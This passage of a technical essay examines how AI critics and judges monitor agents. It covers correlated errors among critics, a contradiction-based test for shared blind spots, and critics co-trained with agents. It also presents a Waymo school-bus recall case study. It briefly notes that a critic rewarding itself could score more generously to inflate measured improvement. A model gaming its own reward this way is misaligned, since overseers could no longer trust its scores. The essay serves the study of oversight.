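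$$\text{variance of the average error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding critics shrinks the individual part of their average error towards zero but leaves the common part unchanged. Disagreement between critics depends only on the individual part, so a developer who uses it as a warning sign is checking only for errors that averaging already reduces.

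Suppose five critics score an episode in which the robot has opened the wrong drawer, and the correct score is 0. Each critic gives about 0.6 because a drawer is open, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the five scores cuts that deviation to 0.09, but the average is still about 0.6. The scores would look the same if the correct score were 0.6 and the critics shared no error. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that critics' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the critics share. Detecting it requires information from outside the group, such as a measured outcome.

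Averaging can still help. In one of their experiments, a small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and a group of judges picked one. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how far the winning answer's score exceeded its true quality. None of five alternatives to the plain average, such as taking the lowest score or weighting the judges by how their errors varied, picked correct answers measurably more often. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

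### Contradictions as a test without labels

Critics' answers to several related questions can contain more information than a single score. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, which we can tell without checking the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake.

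Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, they also both accept the true claim, and these contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so without labels they look just like correct answers. No label-free test can guarantee a higher minimum without further assumptions.

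Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on several sets of claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The test works worst on models that have learned to answer paired claims consistently, because their remaining errors rarely produce a contradiction. Finding few contradictions can therefore mean either that two models share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent.

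A developer could try the same test on a robot critic by asking whether the robot opened only the middle drawer, then whether it opened only the top one. The answers cannot both be yes. Robometer gave high scores to episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer, whichever of the two drawers the instruction named, so a test like this might have exposed its weakness before anyone labelled an episode. The test would not expose a critic that consistently mistakes the middle drawer for the top one.

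The same experiments give a reason not to choose a critic only because it comes from another model family. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because correlation affects only the second term of the formula for undetected failures, and a model from another family may offset the lower correlation by making more errors of its own.

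Reading the probes instead of the models' text answers helped more, lowering the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The drop came almost entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as strongly correlated as the errors in the text answers. For a developer choosing between two critics, a large difference in accuracy on the agent's failures may therefore matter more than a difference in origin.

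### Critics that learn alongside the agent

A critic kept apart from the agent still has a weakness if it never changes, because the agent's mistakes change during training. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the failures of a language-model agent early, midway and late in its training, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each one. The common causes shifted from phase to phase in all four environments they tested, so a critic that gives useful feedback on early mistakes may be of little use on later ones.

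Their method, ECHO, trains the agent and the critic together. The critic here writes advice instead of supplying the reward:

1. The agent attempts a task, and an external evaluator scores the attempt.
2. The critic receives the attempt and its score, and writes eight separate diagnoses of what went wrong.
3. The agent tries again with each diagnosis, and the evaluator scores the new attempts.
4. The agent learns from the new scores, and the critic learns from the improvement.

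If the score rises from $s_o$ to $s_r$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}$$

The critic receives a reward of 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 but only 0.05 for one from 0.10 to 0.15, which encourages it to keep looking for small faults in good attempts.

With a small Qwen3 model as the agent, ECHO scored 77.9 on average over the four environments, compared with 70.6 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without a critic. In ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator, success rose from 87.5% to 91.3%. Freezing the critic lowered the four results by 8.3 points on average (the paper gives 9.25, which does not match its table). In ALFWorld and a simulated science laboratory, the agent did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic.

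*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a single set of weights for both agent and critic, with one prompt for solving the task and another for criticising a failed attempt. The paper reports average gains over GRPO of 6.4 points on tasks such as ALFWorld and online shopping, and 7.0 points on mathematics. The resulting 8-billion-parameter critic helped the agent about as much as a frozen 32-billion-parameter critic and wrote much shorter comments.

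Most of ICRL's improvement over GRPO seems to come from using written criticism rather than from training the critic. Lin and colleagues also tested an earlier method that uses written criticism but does not train the critic, and ICRL beat it by only about 1 point on the agent tasks and 2 points on mathematics. ECHO's comparison with its own frozen critic is stronger evidence that staleness matters.

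ICRL and ECHO both give up some independence between agent and critic. In ICRL, every update to the agent also changes the critic, so a new misunderstanding of the task can enter both at once. ECHO keeps separate weights, but by default both models start from the same pretrained network, and the critic learns to fit this particular agent. Both methods keep the most important kind of independence, a reward from outside the pair. In ALFWorld, that reward depends on whether the agent has completed the household task. Neither critic has to detect failure, because ECHO gives its critic the score and ICRL calls its critic only after an attempt has failed.

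A robot critic that supplies the reward is different, because if it learned from its own scores in the same way, it could raise the measured improvement by scoring more generously, and the agent's training would not correct this. Li and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this risk, in which the critic may learn to exploit a biased external reward and the agent may inherit the bias. The remedy for an outdated scoring critic is therefore to retrain it on recent episodes with measured outcomes, so that its own scores don't determine whether the agent has succeeded.

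### The missing measurements on robots

Apart from Knight and Leveson's programs, all of these measurements come from text, including the household tasks in ALFWorld, which have no images. The correlation of 0.391 comes from language models that classify sentences, so it is not an estimate for two critics that watch a robot arm. It is even less suitable as an estimate of the correlation between a critic's errors and an agent's.

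Errors could be more correlated among robot critics than among text judges. Many robot critics start from Qwen3-VL models, including RoboReward, the three critics that Wu and colleagues made, and the success detector that Gumbsch and colleagues used. Robot critics may also receive the same camera view, a source of shared error that text judges don't have.

It could also be lower, at least between agent and critic. The language-model judges often had to answer the same question as the model they were judging, so a gap in their shared knowledge affected both the answer and the judgment. A robot critic doesn't have to move the arm, so if an agent drops a cup through poor motor control, that weakness doesn't make its critic more likely to miss the mistake.

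Robometer and RoboReward 8B may share errors, since both gave high average scores to wrong-object failures in the drawer experiment, but averages don't show whether they were wrong about the same episodes. To test this, a developer would score one set of failed episodes with both critics, use the object positions to identify each critic's misses, and compare the share that both missed with the product of their separate miss rates. The developer would also need to repeat the comparison within each kind of failure, because two critics that both miss wrong-object failures more often than other failures will have correlated errors overall, even if their misses within each kind are unrelated.

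## Evidence from deployed robotaxis

On public roads, a critic can be checked against crashes, traffic citations and video from other people's cameras, but not against stored object positions. Waymo's driverless taxis are a good case because the fleet is large and the company describes a separate Critic. Waymo's crash record is very good, but over the same period its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children.

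### The crash record

By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
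| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 38. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a later update that covers more than 220 million miles to March 2026 and reports 94% fewer serious crashes.

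Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%.

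Waymo does the calculation itself but lists the federal reports it counted so that others can repeat it. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

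None of these figures depends on the Critic's scores, so they are better evidence of safety than a rise in those scores would be.

Judging an individual crash is harder. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) reported that, according to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure is an estimate from Waymo's own model of a human driver.

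The crash record also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Austin by the end of 2025, where human drivers would have had about two, but its cars were driving past stopped school buses there that autumn.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and traffic has to wait until the arm goes back in. In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA aired video of a Waymo car that came from a side street and stopped, but then, instead of waiting, drove around the front of a school bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of the coverage. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably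 happened before.

Waymo later explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

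The filing also shows that Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in such events. The filing doesn't mention the Critic, and because the television video and the first citations also date from September, it can't show whether Waymo would have acted as quickly without outside pressure.

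Waymo wrote a fix and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation".

Austin's school district could check the result because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. On 20 November, its lawyers told Waymo that the cameras had recorded five more violations since 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain a further violation on 1 December, mentioned in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

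The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo declined, saying it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). On 10 December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall involved no new software because every car already had the November update.

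Early that month, the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of Waymo's cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 in all.

### What happened on 12 January

One of the 24 shows how a human check can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

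Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars. While it waited, a fourth car went past. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hit.

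The software was right to stop, and the question it sent to a human assistant raised the right possibility, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why. The assistant may have misread a clear picture, or the picture may not have shown the lights and stop arms well. If the picture was unclear, asking a person about the same view would have added little independent information.

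This matters for critics too, because developers often treat human answers as correct when they train or test one. If Waymo had labelled the scene with the assistant's answer, a critic that correctly flagged the car for passing the bus would have appeared wrong. The camera on the bus was a better check because it had a different view, belonged to someone other than Waymo, and recorded vehicles that passed while the stop arms were out.

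### The dispute over the fix

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, argues that Waymo's explanation does not fit the evidence. The recall describes cars that stop or slow down for a bus and then set off too early, but Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed. The district's transport director also said that some cars did not stop at all. If both are right, the update may have fixed the fault that Waymo found and left others in place.

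Koopman concludes that Waymo's validation can't be trusted because two attempts to fix the problem failed. That count is doubtful, since he treats the November update and the December recall as separate attempts although they involved the same software. But even one failure matters, because Waymo had tested the update specifically for this behaviour. He also points out that Waymo drove most of its miles on earlier software, so a good record over those miles could not rule out a fault introduced in the August release.

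Waymo responded to the January violations by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries and a "material improvement" since the update. The pedestrian figures are evidence about the cars' safety in general, but only weak evidence about this situation. Nobody has reported a collision in any of Austin's 24 violations, but with so few cases, the chance of hitting someone on each illegal pass could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

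The two sides also disagree about whether human drivers do better. The district has ticketed human drivers more than 7,000 times, so Waymo's share of the violations is tiny. Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations equal 12% of its fleet, compared with roughly 1% of human drivers. His comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a taxi that works all day meets many more buses than a private car does. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, but neither Koopman nor Waymo gives that figure.

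Koopman's point about learning is stronger. According to the district, about 98% of the drivers who got a ticket in the first semester did not get another. Waymo's cars share their driving software, so a fault can recur across the fleet until an update removes it.

### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. A recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

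Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the fifty weeks after. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. Waymo's fleet was also driving more, from about 2 million miles a week in autumn 2025 to over 4 million by the time of Waymo's 170-million-mile update. So the fix may have helped a good deal without being sufficient.

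Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if the later incidents happened mainly between November and March. Several months of term without a citation would be a clear change from 24 violations in less than half a school year, provided Austin's cameras were still running and Waymo's cars were still driving there during school hours.

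Citations are an incomplete count of violations. They depend on a camera or a police officer being there, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to a citation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives figures for only two school districts, with 19 violations in Austin (the district's earlier total) and 6 in Atlanta. Yet Austin accounts for only about 6% of the miles in Waymo's record to the end of 2025. Austin's school buses may be unusually hard for the cars to handle, or other cities may have had violations that nobody recorded.

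### Was it a shared error?

After an update passed Waymo's checks, cameras outside the company's control recorded more of the behaviour that the update was meant to stop. The Critic's job includes checking road driving for breaches of traffic law, so one possible explanation is that it had the same blind spot as the Driver. Several other explanations also fit these events, and no public source gives the Critic's score for any of the incidents or shows whether Waymo used it to validate the update.

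| Possible explanation | What Waymo's records would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| The Critic shared the Driver's mistake | Good scores for illegal passes, mainly in scenes that the Driver had misread |
| The tests contained too few scenes of the right kind | Few test scenes that resembled the later violations |
| The simulator was unrealistic | The updated Driver waits in simulated copies of scenes where the real car drove on |
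| Remote assistants gave wrong answers | A human reply shortly before the car moved |
| The update fixed only one of several faults | Different causes before and after the update |
| Waymo accepted some remaining violations | A predicted rate above zero when it approved the update |

Human error played a part on 12 January, but that one incident doesn't explain the others. Koopman's reading of the videos points to several faults. The last row matters because Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. If the standard was to do better than people, the checks could have measured the remaining violations accurately and still passed the update, in which case a more accurate Critic would not have changed the decision.

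Testing could also miss violations simply because it included too few scenes, even if the simulator and the Critic were both perfect. If the updated Driver handled 1,000 test encounters without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would average three violations a week.

NHTSA has asked for much of the information needed to separate these explanations. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software each car was running at the time of an incident, and what part remote assistants had played. It also asked for the results of any relevant simulations and how Waymo first learned of each incident.

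That last item could provide a rough measure of Waymo's internal monitoring. The bus cameras recorded violations independently of Waymo's scores, so the share of those violations that Waymo had already flagged estimates how much its monitoring catches. If it had flagged 18 of Austin's 24, for example, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 88%. The estimate would apply only to buses with cameras, and a low figure would not show why Waymo missed the rest.

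Waymo could test whether the Critic shares the Driver's errors by comparing how well it detects two sets of illegal passes. The first set would be the real violations, excluding those in which a remote assistant told the car to go. Engineers would create the second set by taking scenes in which the Driver correctly waits and forcing the simulated car past the bus. If the Critic caught 95% of the forced passes but only 40% of the real ones, it would be missing violations more often in scenes where the Driver also goes wrong. Engineers would have to replay the real violations in the same simulator before scoring them, so that differences between real and generated sensor data could not cause the gap.
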